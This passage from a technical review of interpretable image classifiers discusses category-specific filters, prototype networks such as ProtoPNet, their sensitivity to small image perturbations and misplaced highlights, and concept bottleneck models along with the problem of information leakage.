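| Guo and colleagues | 95.1% | 94.8% | 33.3% | 0.243 |

The results for the gates contradict the original ones. Liang and colleagues found no loss of accuracy and higher mutual information than in an ordinary network, while Guo and colleagues found a loss of 12 percentage points and lower mutual information. The two groups used different residual networks and training settings, which may explain the difference. On the other two datasets that Guo and colleagues tried, the gated network's accuracy was within one percentage point of the ordinary network's. Still, the method seems sensitive to how it is set up.

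The removal test in the table is also biased towards the new method. An ordinary network has no groups, so Guo and colleagues assigned its filters to categories at random. Unsurprisingly, removing a random set of filters barely affected it. Liang and colleagues made a fairer comparison by removing the ordinary network's most relevant filters. The high accuracy with only one group active is also weak evidence if the network's own prediction selects the group in testing, as it does in training, because a network with only its "cat" filters active will naturally predict "cat".

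How much a network depends on its groups also varies with its design. On the six VOC animals, removing a group lowered the accuracy of a VGG-11 network from 84.0% to 34.6%, but lowered that of EfficientNet-B0, a newer design, only from 94.0% to 87.3%. The other filters in EfficientNet-B0 evidently carry most of the information needed to recognise the animal, so someone who looked only at the "horse" group would miss much of what the network can use to recognise a horse.

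Guo and colleagues' results support the worry about large numbers of categories. Their method lowered accuracy from 75.5% to 72.4% with 100 categories, and from 61.9% to 55.5% with 200. Their networks differ from the 2018 design, but both reserve filters for particular categories, so the 2018 design might well lose accuracy in the same way.

These comparisons do not independently test the claim that filters represent parts. Liang and colleagues did not compare their network with the 2018 network, and Guo and colleagues retrained only its 2021 successor. The successor's low mutual information suggests that its filters were not closely tied to categories, although Shen and colleagues designed a loss to make different groups of filters respond to different categories. This measure doesn't show whether the filters represent parts, because it concerns only categories.

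Guo and colleagues object that the filters of the 2018 network and its successor need a separate method to reveal what they represent, whereas the filters in their own network are named after the categories. This removes the problem of naming filters but makes the names less useful. If a network classifies a picture as a cat, learning that its "cat" filters were active adds little. Learning that a filter for a cat's ears was active would be more informative, provided the filter really detected ears.

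## Can a network classify by comparing images with learned examples?

A prototype network classifies an image by comparing parts of it with learned reference examples, called prototypes, that correspond to parts of real training images. This gives people a picture for each detector, whereas they have to name the filters of an interpretable convolutional network themselves. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the best-known design, the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet. It might classify a bird as a red-bellied woodpecker because its head resembles that of one woodpecker in the training data and its wing resembles another's.

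### From patches to scores

ProtoPNet begins with the convolutional layers of a standard network. They turn an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 positions, each with a vector, which is a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers. Each position corresponds to a patch of 32 by 32 pixels. A prototype is a vector of the same length. For each prototype $p$, the network finds the closest of the 49 patch vectors $z$ and converts its distance into a similarity score:

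$$g_p = \max_{z}\; \log \frac{\lVert z-p\rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z-p\rVert^2 + \epsilon}.$$

Here $\lVert z-p\rVert^2$ is the squared distance between the two vectors, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the score finite. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, an exact match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 0.01 scores 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7.

The last layer is linear, so the total for each class is a weighted sum of the scores. Suppose a network has only three prototypes and two classes, cardinal and tanager. These distances and scores for a picture of a cardinal are invented:

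| Prototype | Squared distance to closest patch | Similarity score | Weight for cardinal | Weight for tanager |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardinal's crest | 0.01 | 4.6 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Cardinal's beak | 0.1 | 2.4 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Tanager's wing | 1 | 0.7 | −0.5 | 1 |

The total for cardinal is $4.6 + 2.4 - 0.5 \times 0.7 = 6.65$, and the total for tanager is $0.7 - 0.5 \times (4.6 + 2.4) = -2.8$. Converting the totals into probabilities gives the cardinal more than 99.9%. Chen and colleagues used ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species, so their network adds up 2,000 scores for every species.

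### How training chooses the prototypes

Training has three stages. In the first, the last layer's weights stay fixed at 1 for a prototype's own class and −0.5 for every other class, while the program adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes. It minimises the classification error plus $\lambda_1 \text{Clst} + \lambda_2 \text{Sep}$, where

$$\text{Clst} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \min_{p \in P_{y_i}} \min_{z} \lVert z-p\rVert^2, \qquad \text{Sep} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \min_{p \notin P_{y_i}} \min_{z} \lVert z-p\rVert^2.$$

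The sums run over the $n$ training images, $z$ runs over the patches of image $i$, and $P_{y_i}$ is the set of prototypes for that image's class. The clustering loss, Clst, is low if every image has a patch close to a prototype of its own class. The separation loss, Sep, is low if all patches of every image are far from the prototypes of other classes. The cardinal in the example would contribute 0.01 to the first sum and −1 to the second.

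At this point a prototype is only a list of numbers, with no picture to show for it. The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the closest patch vector from any training image of the same class:

$$p \leftarrow \arg\min_{z} \lVert z-p\rVert.$$

Projection could change the network's predictions. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays correct if the prototypes move only a short way and the top class's score is far enough ahead of the second. The required lead is $2m\log((1+\delta)(2-\delta))$, where $m$ is the number of prototypes per class and $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1. With ten prototypes per class, the lead must exceed 13.8 points, so the theorem covers only very confident predictions. It also assumes that a prototype has no effect on other classes.

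The third stage adjusts only the last layer. A penalty pushes the weights between each prototype and the classes it doesn't belong to from −0.5 towards zero, so that the network relies less on missing features, such as the lack of a tanager's wing, to classify a bird as a cardinal.

To display a prototype, Chen and colleagues enlarge its 7 by 7 map of similarity scores to the size of the training image. They then draw the smallest rectangle that encloses the highest 5% of the values. The same procedure marks the matching part of a new image.

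### What the design guarantees

The output is constrained to be a weighted sum of similarity scores, and after projection every prototype must be exactly the vector of a real training patch. The prototypes are therefore part of the computation, unlike example images collected afterwards to illustrate a filter.

A user has to trust that two patches with similar vectors also look alike to a person, and that a vector describes the part of the image inside the rectangle. The model's structure guarantees neither, because ordinary, opaque convolutional layers produce the vectors. The clustering and separation losses encourage patches of the same class to lie close together, but contain no information about which patches people find similar.

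### Accuracy on birds

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with the same networks without prototypes on CUB200-2011, using pictures cropped around each bird. These are average accuracies over three runs:

| Base network | Without prototypes | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% |
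| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% |

Prototypes raised the accuracy of the two weakest networks and lowered that of the other four, by up to 3.5 percentage points. The best ProtoPNet was about two points less accurate than the best ordinary network, a modest loss.

Adding the outputs of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the 85.1% of a strong opaque model. But combining ordinary networks usually makes them more accurate too, and the combined model has 30 prototypes per species instead of ten. Accuracy also depends on cropping. On full photographs, three single ProtoPNets were between 72.7% and 75.7% accurate, four to six points lower than on cropped ones.

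### When similar vectors do not look alike

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested whether image patches that a ProtoPNet rates as similar also look similar to people, and whether patches that look similar to people are also rated as similar by the network. Their first experiment started with a picture in which a prototype of a bird's head matched the head, and searched for a small change to the pixels, at most 3% of the brightness range, that would make the prototype match somewhere else. In one example, the best match moved to the bird's stomach, although the picture looked the same. The network still named the right species, so accuracy tests would not reveal the problem.

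To measure how often this works, they tried to move the match for each of the five highest-scoring prototypes in 200 correctly classified pictures. The attack succeeded for at least one of the five in 99.5% of the pictures with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34. This definition of success is generous, because one prototype was enough and the new position did not have to be absurd.

Adversarial training, which adds deliberately altered pictures to the training data, reduced the rates to 34.0% and 27.0%. It also lowered accuracy on normal pictures by about 20 percentage points, from 75.8% to 56.3% and from 79.6% to 58.8%.

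In the second experiment, which involved no attacker, Hoffmann and colleagues applied strong JPEG compression to the training pictures of 100 of the 200 species, as might happen if the pictures came from different sources. The compression is hard to see, but the networks learned to use it. With ResNet-34, accuracy was 82.1% when the test pictures followed the same pattern and 46.1% when none had the extra compression. Similarity scores fell sharply on the uncompressed versions, and different prototypes scored highest. A user who saw a matching head or wing would not learn that the score depended partly on compression. An ordinary network might well learn the same shortcut, but prototypes are used partly to expose such shortcuts.

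This problem was easier to reduce. When Hoffmann and colleagues compressed a random half of all training pictures, regardless of species, the scores became much steadier. Accuracy on the original test pictures was 77.7% with ResNet-34, compared with 79.6% for a network trained normally.

*Birds look like cars* (2025) describes a more extreme mismatch, in which ProtoViT, a prototype network built on a vision transformer instead of convolutional layers, was made to classify birds by comparing them with patches from photographs of cars. Training with car prototypes alone lowered accuracy by about 12.5 percentage points on average, but a specially designed manipulation recovered about 9 of these. Some of the matches have a visible basis, such as the colour orange. Nobody would choose this model by accident, but it satisfies the same constraint on the form of the decision as a sensible model,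 and its accuracy is only a few points lower.

Restricting the layers that produce the vectors can limit sudden changes in similarity. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) proposes a Lipschitz constraint, under which a change of size $r$ in the input can move the vector by at most $Lr$, for a fixed number $L$. The classifier then chooses the class of the nearest prototype. Suppose the nearest prototype of the right class is at distance 2, the nearest of any other class is at distance 5, and $L = 1$. A change of size $r$ can increase the first distance by at most $r$ and reduce the second by at most $r$, so no change smaller than 1.5 can alter the decision. Even with this protection, people still need to be able to understand the prototypes.

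### Does the highlighted patch produce the score?

Each of the 49 vectors, like any unit in a late layer, can depend on a much larger area than its own 32 by 32 pixels, so a score shown with a rectangle around a bird's head may also depend on other parts of the image. The enlarged map also looks more precise than it is. *An Overview of Prototype Formulations for Interpretable Deep Learning* (2024) points out that any smooth gradient in it probably comes from enlarging a 7 by 7 grid.

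Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured how pixels outside the rectangle affect a prototype's score. For each test picture of a bird, they took the prototype with the highest score and searched for changes outside its rectangle that would lower that score. If the score depended only on pixels inside the rectangle, these changes would not affect it.

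They tested ProtoPNet and three successors. TesNet measures similarity differently, ProtoPool lets classes share prototypes, and ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree. In the table, "shift" is the percentage of the total area covered by the old and new rectangles that lies in only one of them. "Repaired" networks received the best version of the additional training that Sacha and colleagues devised.

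| Network | Shift | Fall in score | Accuracy on original pictures | Accuracy on altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 76.4% | 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet, repaired | 8.5% | 1.7% | 76.5% | 74.0% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 81.6% | 75.8% |
| TesNet, repaired | 9.0% | 0.1% | 82.6% | 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 80.8% | 76.0% |
| ProtoPool, repaired | 30.0% | 8.4% | 81.2% | 77.4% |
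| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 82.5% | 70.4% |
| ProtoTree, repaired | 20.7% | 1.7% | 82.9% | 78.0% |

In an ordinary ProtoPNet, changes outside the rectangle lowered the top score by almost a quarter on average. The changes were designed to lower the score, so this drop shows how much the surroundings can affect it, not how much they contribute in a normal picture.

The repair has two parts. One covers random rectangles in half of the training pictures with grey or noise, which encourages the network to use local detail. The other passes each picture through the network a second time with everything outside the highlighted area blanked out, and penalises any difference between the two similarity maps. This second pass lengthens training by about 40%. For ProtoPNet, covering random rectangles alone reduced the fall in score from 23.7% to 5.0% and raised accuracy to 78.6%. The repair worked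 much less well for ProtoPool, whose highlighted rectangles moved almost as far as before.

Both parts are soft constraints. A designer can also impose a hard constraint by choosing convolutional layers in which each vector depends on only a small area of the image. *This actually looks like that* (2024) does this with BagNet, a network built from such layers, so pixels far from a patch cannot affect its score. However, each vector then lacks information from the rest of the image, even when the surroundings would help to identify a part.

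### When a few prototypes are not enough

Even if every patch and score is right, a user who sees only the highest-scoring prototypes may misunderstand the decision. In *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025) describe an imaginary network that uses five prototypes to tell emperor penguins from royal penguins. In one picture, the prototype for a royal penguin's beak scores 8 and none of the others scores above 3. The totals are 115 for royal and 47 for emperor, so "it has a royal beak" seems a good explanation. In a second picture, the beak also scores 8, but two emperor prototypes score 6 and 7, which raises the emperor total to 137 and changes the network's answer to emperor. The royal beak is still the top prototype, so the user would see the same explanation for opposite decisions.

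Soria and colleagues therefore look for explanations that are sufficient, meaning that every image which fits the explanation gets the same prediction. An explanation is a set of distances between particular patches and particular prototypes. Each known distance limits the others. If a patch is 1 away from one prototype, and that prototype is 5 away from a second, the patch must be between 4 and 6 away from the second. The program uses these limits to calculate the highest and lowest possible score for every prototype. The explanation is sufficient if the predicted class wins for all scores in those ranges. A sufficient explanation may need many more distances than a person wants to read, and it guarantees only the prediction, not that the patches look alike. The argument about distances doesn't carry over directly to networks that measure similarity in another way, a gap that *Beyond $L_2$*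 (2026) addresses.

*ProtoSolo* (2025) describes a network that needs less explanation because it bases each decision on a single prototype, the one with the highest score. On images of birds and cars, it reportedly matches the accuracy of the best interpretable methods. It compares whole feature maps instead of single patch vectors, so its one comparison can use information from across the image. It also omits projection, because abruptly replacing the prototypes can reduce accuracy.

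### Choosing among many good prototype networks

Prototypes make some faults easy to spot, such as a prototype that shows only background, but correcting them has usually meant retraining the network. Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, let users choose from a Rashomon set of almost equally good networks. Their method, Proto-RSet, keeps the convolutional layers and prototypes of a trained ProtoPNet and varies only the last layer. Near the best weights $w^*$, the loss $\ell$ is approximately quadratic, so the acceptable weights $w$ are those for which

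$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w-w^*)^\top H\,(w-w^*) \le \theta - \ell(w^*).$$

Here $\theta$ is the highest loss that the user accepts, and the matrix $H$ describes how quickly the loss rises in each direction. The program removes a prototype by setting its weight to zero and looking for acceptable values of the other weights.

An invented example shows why the other weights have to change. Suppose two prototypes largely duplicate each other, both have a weight of 1, and $H$ has 1 on its diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. Setting the second weight to zero raises the loss by 0.5, but by only 0.095 if the first weight also rises to 1.9. In one of the real networks, removing a prototype roughly doubled the weight of another.

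For 2,000 prototypes and 200 species, the full matrix would take about 640 gigabytes. Donnelly and colleagues therefore let each prototype affect only its own class, which reduces this to 16 megabytes. (The paper's figures are eight times as high, apparently because they counted bits as bytes.) They computed the set in less than 20 minutes for each of 18 combinations of dataset and base network, and removing a prototype took at most a few seconds. Test accuracy did not drop substantially when they removed up to 100 random prototypes.

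They also trained a bird classifier on pictures with added coloured squares and asked volunteers to pick out the prototypes that had learned the squares. Removing these prototypes, about 81 per volunteer, took 2.1 minutes of computing and lowered accuracy by 0.5 percentage points on average. An earlier method that retrains the network took 94 minutes. Retraining only the last layer with a penalty on the unwanted prototypes took 8.4 minutes and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, so the main advantage of removal over this simple alternative was speed in this test. But the penalty only discourages the use of unwanted prototypes, so those a user had "removed" could keep some weight.

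In a network that classified skin lesions, 10 of the 21 prototypes either did not focus on the lesion or duplicated another prototype. Removing nine of them raised test accuracy slightly, from 70.4% to 71.0%. The tenth seemed to focus on something irrelevant, but according to Proto-RSet, every acceptable network needed it. When Donnelly and colleagues removed it anyway, accuracy fell to 57.9%, so the network did depend on a prototype that made no medical sense. Proto-RSet can add new candidate prototypes from the training images, but they come from the same convolutional layers. If those layers have not learned a better feature, someone has to retrain them.

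## What happens when a network must predict through named concepts?

The prototypes in a prototype network have pictures but no names, so the user has to work out what each one stands for. A concept bottleneck model uses named concepts. It scores an image for each concept on a fixed list, such as "black wings" or "hooked beak", and then predicts the label from those scores alone. The idea dates from at least 2009 but had lost ground to more accurate networks without concepts when *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived it. It has since become popular. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys roughly 100 papers, of which two date from 2020 and 50 from 2025.

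### From an image to concepts, and from concepts to a label

To convert an ordinary network, a designer resizes one layer so that it has one unit per concept, and trains each unit to match human labels for its concept. The layers up to that point form a function $g$ from the image $x$ to the concept scores $\hat{c}$, and the rest form a function $f$ from the scores to the prediction $\hat{y}$:

$$\hat{c} = g(x), \qquad \hat{y} = f(\hat{c}).$$

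The network's structure forces every prediction to pass through the concept scores, but it doesn't guarantee that each score measures the concept it is named after. That depends on training, so a unit called "bone spurs" measures bone spurs only to the extent that it was trained to.

Users can correct a concept's score and see the prediction change. For example, a hypothetical model might grade knee arthritis from 0 to 3 as 0.6 × joint narrowing + 0.4 × bone spurs, with both concepts also scored from 0 to 3. If an X-ray scores 2.5 for narrowing and 2 for spurs, the grade is 2.3. A radiologist who sees that the supposed spur is a flaw in the image can set its score to 0, which lowers the grade to 1.5. This change shows how the model uses bone spurs, but not how removing a real spur would affect the patient.

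Koh and colleagues compared three ways to train such a model:

- **Independent:** $f$ learns from the true concept labels, and $g$ learns separately to predict those labels.
- **Sequential:** $g$ learns first, and $f$ then learns from the scores that $g$ produces.
- **Joint:** both learn together, by minimising the task loss plus $\lambda$ times the concept loss.

Independent training does not expose $f$ to $g$'s mistakes before the model is in use. Joint training avoids this problem, but it lets the scores match their concepts less closely when that improves performance on the task.

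### Results on knees and birds

The knee data contained 36,369 X-rays with ten concepts graded by radiologists. The bird data were the 11,788 photographs of 200 species described earlier, with 112 yes-or-no concepts. The knee errors below are root mean square errors on the 0-to-3 scale.

| Model | Knee error | Birds misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
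| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |
| Ordinary network that also learns the concepts | 0.425 | 16.2% |

The bottleneck models did slightly better than the ordinary network on knees, but they also had concept labels to learn from. The network in the last row had the same labels but no bottleneck, and it did almost as well, so most of the gain probably came from the labels. On birds, comparing with that network gives a better estimate of how much the bottleneck reduces accuracy, which is about 4 percentage points with joint training and 8 with the other two methods.

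Models trained to predict through named concepts got 3.1% to 3.4% of the bird concepts wrong, or about four per picture. When Koh and colleagues tried to recover the same concepts from an ordinary network after training, 9.3% were wrong. This supports training with concepts from the start if the designer already knows which ones matter.

"Concept Bottleneck Models" also tests bird classifiers on pictures with misleading backgrounds. In the training pictures, each species appeared against its own kind of background, such as a forest path, and the test pictures swapped these backgrounds between species. The ordinary network misclassified 62.7% of the birds, while the joint model, trained to predict concepts and species together, misclassified 48.2%. Several species share each concept, so each concept appears against many backgrounds, which makes the background a less useful clue to the concept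 than to the species.

### Correcting scores at test time

Koh and colleagues simulated an expert's corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the stored labels. In the knee task, correcting two concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent training did best when they corrected all ten, because its $f$ had learned from true concept labels. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) later reported an error of only 0.16 when the model received the true values of all ten concepts. But this task suits the method unusually well, since radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade.

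Corrections also improved accuracy on birds, though it took several to make a large difference. Koh and colleagues call these results optimistic. They gave every bird of a species the same concept labels, so a full set of correct answers is almost enough to identify the species. The simulated expert also made no mistakes, whereas real users do.

Replacing the predicted knee scores with the true values slightly increased the error when $\lambda$ was very small. These corrections helped less when the small network $f$ was replaced with a linear layer, even though the model was about as accurate before correction. Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

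### How a correct score can give away the answer

Concept scores can contain information unrelated to their concepts, a problem known as leakage. Suppose a model has to tell crows from ravens, and one of its concepts is "has a beak", which is true of every picture. The model scores this concept 0.91 for every crow and 0.99 for every raven. If any score above 0.5 counts as "yes", its accuracy on this concept is 100%. But the final layer can still use the score to separate the species by computing $100 \times (\text{score} - 0.95)$, which is −4 for a crow and 4 for a raven. The logistic function turns these into a 2% and a 98% probability of "raven".

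Joint training strongly favors this result. If the species are equally common, the average concept loss is 0.052. Giving every picture a score of 0.99 would reduce that loss by only 0.042, but it would raise the task loss from 0.018 to 0.693 because the final layer could do no better than chance. The difference between the scores would therefore survive even with $\lambda = 1$, and Koh and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.01$ for birds.

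Correcting a concept score then makes the prediction worse. If a user sets a crow's beak score to its true value of 1, the final layer computes a score of 5 for "raven", and the probability of "raven" rises from 2% to 99%.

### The early demonstrations

Margeloiu and colleagues looked for leakage by training knee models with only one concept each. Predicting the grade from the true value of a single concept gave errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models' errors were between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts, so the single unit must have contained much more information about the grade than its concept does. The independent models' errors were about the same as those from the true concepts, and Margeloiu and colleagues suggested that only independent training might work as intended.

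Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that leakage also occurs in sequential models, where $g$ never learns from the task. They trained a model to decide whether handwritten digits were odd or even, using the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", and removed every 4 and 5 from the data. Both concepts were false for every picture, so accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%. A digit that looks a little like a 4 gets a higher score for "is a 4" than one that looks nothing like it, and these small differences carry information about which digit it is.

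Leakage can also make up for a missing concept. In another experiment, the task was to say whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the joint model had concepts for only the first two. If these two numbers have the same sign, they determine the answer. Half the time their signs differ, and the answer depends on the third number. The best possible AUROC from the two true concepts is therefore 0.875, but the model reached 0.999. Adding an unlabelled unit for the missing concept did not solve the problem, because the unit did not reliably learn it.

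One remedy is to round the scores to 0 or 1 before the final layer. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on data whose concepts contained no information about the label, and accuracy fell from a high level to near chance, the correct result for such data. But rounding does not always help. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can carry a good deal of information about simple images. Twenty such concepts allow about a million combinations.

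A concept's score may also depend on the wrong part of the picture. Margeloiu and colleagues found that saliency maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023), models could predict a part's features without seeing the part. The labels probably encourage this, because if every picture of a species has the same labels, the network has to predict the leg colour even when the legs are hidden, and the easiest way is to recognise the species first. Saliency maps are weak evidence, though, and Margeloiu and colleagues say existing methods may be poorly suited to concepts.

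### Concept whitening

Concept whitening, a method from 2020, names some directions in a hidden layer but doesn't force the network to predict only through them. It first transforms the layer's outputs so that no two dimensions are correlated across the training images. It then rotates the axes until example images of a chosen concept score as high as possible on one of them. The later layers use all the axes, including the unnamed ones.

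Mahinpei and colleagues tested whether each named axis contained only its own concept. Their network predicted whether a digit was less than 4. They aligned two axes with "is a 1" and "is a 2" and left the others free, some of which could represent "is a 3". The network passed the method's own purity tests, but they could still predict all three concepts from any single axis.

One reason is that two quantities can be uncorrelated and still closely related. If $u$ is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, its correlation with $u^2$ is zero, even though $u$ determines $u^2$. Another reason is that the purity tests reduced each concept's activity to one number, while the later layers received all of its values. Whitening therefore makes a concept easier to find in the network, but an axis named after one concept may still carry other information.

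### Measuring leakage

Accuracy does not reveal leakage, so Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2026), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposed two scores based on mutual information $I$ and entropy $H$. The concepts-task leakage score for concept $i$ is

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right),$$

where $\hat{c}_i$ is the learned score, $c_i$ the true concept and $y$ the label. In the beak example, the true concept reveals nothing about the species and the learned score reveals everything, so the leakage is $(1-0)/1 = 1$, the maximum. The interconcept leakage score does the same for pairs of concepts. Let $N(a,b)$ be the mutual information of two quantities divided by the square root of the product of their entropies. The score is then

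$$\text{ICL}_{ij} = \max\bigl(0,\; N(\hat{c}_i,\hat{c}_j) - N(c_i,c_j)\bigr).$$

The measure is positive if, for example, the network's scores for "striped" and "red" rise and fall together more than stripes and redness do in the data. Because these measures are computed from single concepts or pairs, they could miss information that appears only when several concepts are combined.

A comparison by Parisini and colleagues shows why such scores are useful. They trained two joint models on pictures of simple 3D shapes, one with $\lambda = 0.1$ and one with $\lambda = 0.01$. Both had an accuracy of 1.000 on concepts and on labels. When the researchers replaced all the predicted concept scores with their true values, the first model still got every label right, but the second model's accuracy fell to about 33%. Almost all of these replacements left the yes-or-no answer for a concept unchanged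 and only removed small differences between scores, which the second model had been relying on.

To check the leakage scores more broadly, Parisini and colleagues compared them with the accuracy that models lost through leakage when all their concepts were corrected. Across eight datasets, the correlation between this loss and concepts-task leakage ranged from 0.49 (skin lesions) to 0.84, and was 0.72 on birds. Their description of the scores as strongly predictive is fair for most of the datasets, but a correlation of 0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation. An earlier measure did worse, and indicated leakage even in models built to have none.

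The scores also helped to identify causes of leakage. Leakage fell as $\lambda$ rose, but never to zero, and very high values interfered with learning the task. Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. The right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread, but none of the biopsy concepts record this, so the model's score for another concept, such as tumour grade, may also encode clues about spread.

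A linear final layer also increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons when the true relationship between concepts and label was not linear. Designers choose linear layers because people can read them, but if the layer is too simple for the task, training may encode the missing complexity in the concept scores, where nobody can see it.

### Concept embeddings

A single number per concept limits accuracy, especially if the list is incomplete. Concept embedding models, introduced in 2022, use vectors instead. For each image and concept, the network computes one vector $v^{+}$ for the concept being present and another $v^{-}$ for its being absent, along with a probability $p$ that it is present. It then mixes the two vectors:

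$$v = p\,v^{+} + (1-p)\,v^{-}.$$

The final layers receive these mixtures. A user corrects a concept by setting its probability to 0 or 1, which selects one of the two vectors. During training, the program makes such corrections at random so that the model learns to respond to them.

Concept labels train only the probability, so the vectors can contain almost anything else about the image. Parisini and colleagues found that accuracy rose with how much information the vectors contained about the label, and was unrelated to how accurately the model predicted the concepts. In an earlier experiment with bird images, removing up to 90% of the concepts left accuracy essentially unchanged, so the model was probably making little use of most of them.

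Stronger concept supervision made each concept's vector more informative about other concepts as well as its own. The usual leakage scores don't work for vectors, so there is no true value to compare this measurement with. Some of the increase is also expected where concepts are naturally related.

Parisini and colleagues also describe "alignment leakage", in which a model learns to put more information about the label into the vector that a correction would select. This can happen because training includes corrections. Confirming that a bird has black wings then improves the prediction partly because the "black wings" vector contains information about the species. They found this leakage on a bird dataset and one synthetic dataset but not on three others. A model can therefore respond well to corrections without using the concepts as a person would.

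### Is leakage always harmful?

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is necessary. He led the development of concept embedding models, so he is partly defending his own designs. He reasons that real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so $I(Y;X \mid C)$, the information about the label $Y$ that the image $X$ adds to the concepts $C$, is above zero. Parisini and colleagues accept that a model with an incomplete list must either lose accuracy or leak information, but conclude that a task with such a list is unsuitable for a concept-based model unless someone supplies more concepts.

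Espinosa Zarlenga would let the missing information through in a controlled way. He divides each learned representation into a part $\bar{C}_i$ that a correction changes and a remainder $R_i$, and calls the leakage benign if

$$I(Y;R \mid C) \approx I(Y;X \mid C) \quad\text{and}\quad I(Y;\bar{C}_i \mid R_i, \hat{C}_{-i}) \approx I(Y;C_i \mid C_{-i}).$$

Here $R$ is all the remainders together, and the subscript $-i$ means every concept except $i$. The first condition requires the remainders to contain everything relevant that the concepts leave out. The second requires each concept's information about the label to be in the part that users can correct.

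To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a term to the training loss, which is the task loss computed with every concept set to its true value. In the beak example, crows and ravens would both have a beak score of 1 in this term, so the final layer would have to find the difference between them somewhere else. Minimising the term provably achieves the first condition, provided that corrections already affect only the concept part. For the second condition, he hypothesises that training tends to find the simplest solution and that keeping each concept in one place is simpler.

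His main example is a bird model with 22 concepts and 500 extra units that have no labels. Without the new term, corrections did not help such a model. With it, they did, and the model compared well with an independently trained one that had only the 22 concepts:

| | Independent | With 500 extra units and the new term |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Concept AUROC | 0.939 | 0.937 |

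He also compared the two models' final layers, which were both linear. For each species, he listed the five units with the largest weights in each model. On average, the two lists shared 4.3 units, about as many as the lists from two independent models trained from different random starts. Without the new term, they shared only two.

These results show that leakage does not always make a model impossible to correct. Many earlier models seem to have been hard to correct partly because their final layer was never trained on corrected scores. Alignment leakage does not explain this example, since a correction here changes one number and leaves the 500 extra units unchanged.

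The results are less convincing on interpretability. The extra units raised accuracy by 26 percentage points, so for at least a quarter of the pictures, the right answer depended on something the concepts do not describe. The five largest weights do not show this, because many smaller contributions can together outweigh the largest ones, as with the imaginary penguin classifier, and because the size of a weight also depends on the scale of its unit.

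Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the list of concepts is incomplete, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either. This conflates explaining why a bird belongs to its species with explaining what the final layer did. If a model uses only 22 concepts, they can't fully explain why the bird belongs to its species, but they do account for everything the final layer did. If the model also uses 500 unnamed units, the concepts no longer fully account for what the final layer did.

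He also trained a network with only the new term and no concept loss, and corrections improved its accuracy too. He takes this as a sign that the term helps a network learn where to represent each concept, and the units did match their concepts moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.81. But the result also supports a warning from Parisini and colleagues that a good response to corrections does not prove that a network is free of leakage.

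The choice between 48% and 73% accuracy is also somewhat artificial, because the experiment used only 22 of the 112 concepts in the bird data. With all 112, the independent model of Koh and colleagues was 76% accurate. The two experiments had different set-ups, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that a longer list of concepts can raise accuracy as much as leakage does. The case for extra units is stronger when a longer list is too expensive or nobody can think of one. Keeping those units separate from the concepts, as Barbiero and colleagues recommend, at least lets a user switch them off and see whether the prediction changes.

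### Concepts from language models

Labelling every image for every concept is expensive. Many recent designs therefore use a language model to suggest concepts that would help to recognise each class, and a vision-language model, trained on images and text together, to label the images. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Barbiero and colleagues, 2026) tested the labelling step by giving every method the same human-made list of concepts.

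The quality of the labels varied greatly across models and datasets. On bird images, 97% of the concepts that a model called Grounding DINO reported were present, and it found 90% of those present. CLIP, a widely used model that scores how well a text fits an image, scored 53% and 58% on the same measures. On computer-generated pictures of simple shapes, CLIP was the best of the three models tested, with 32% and 30%.

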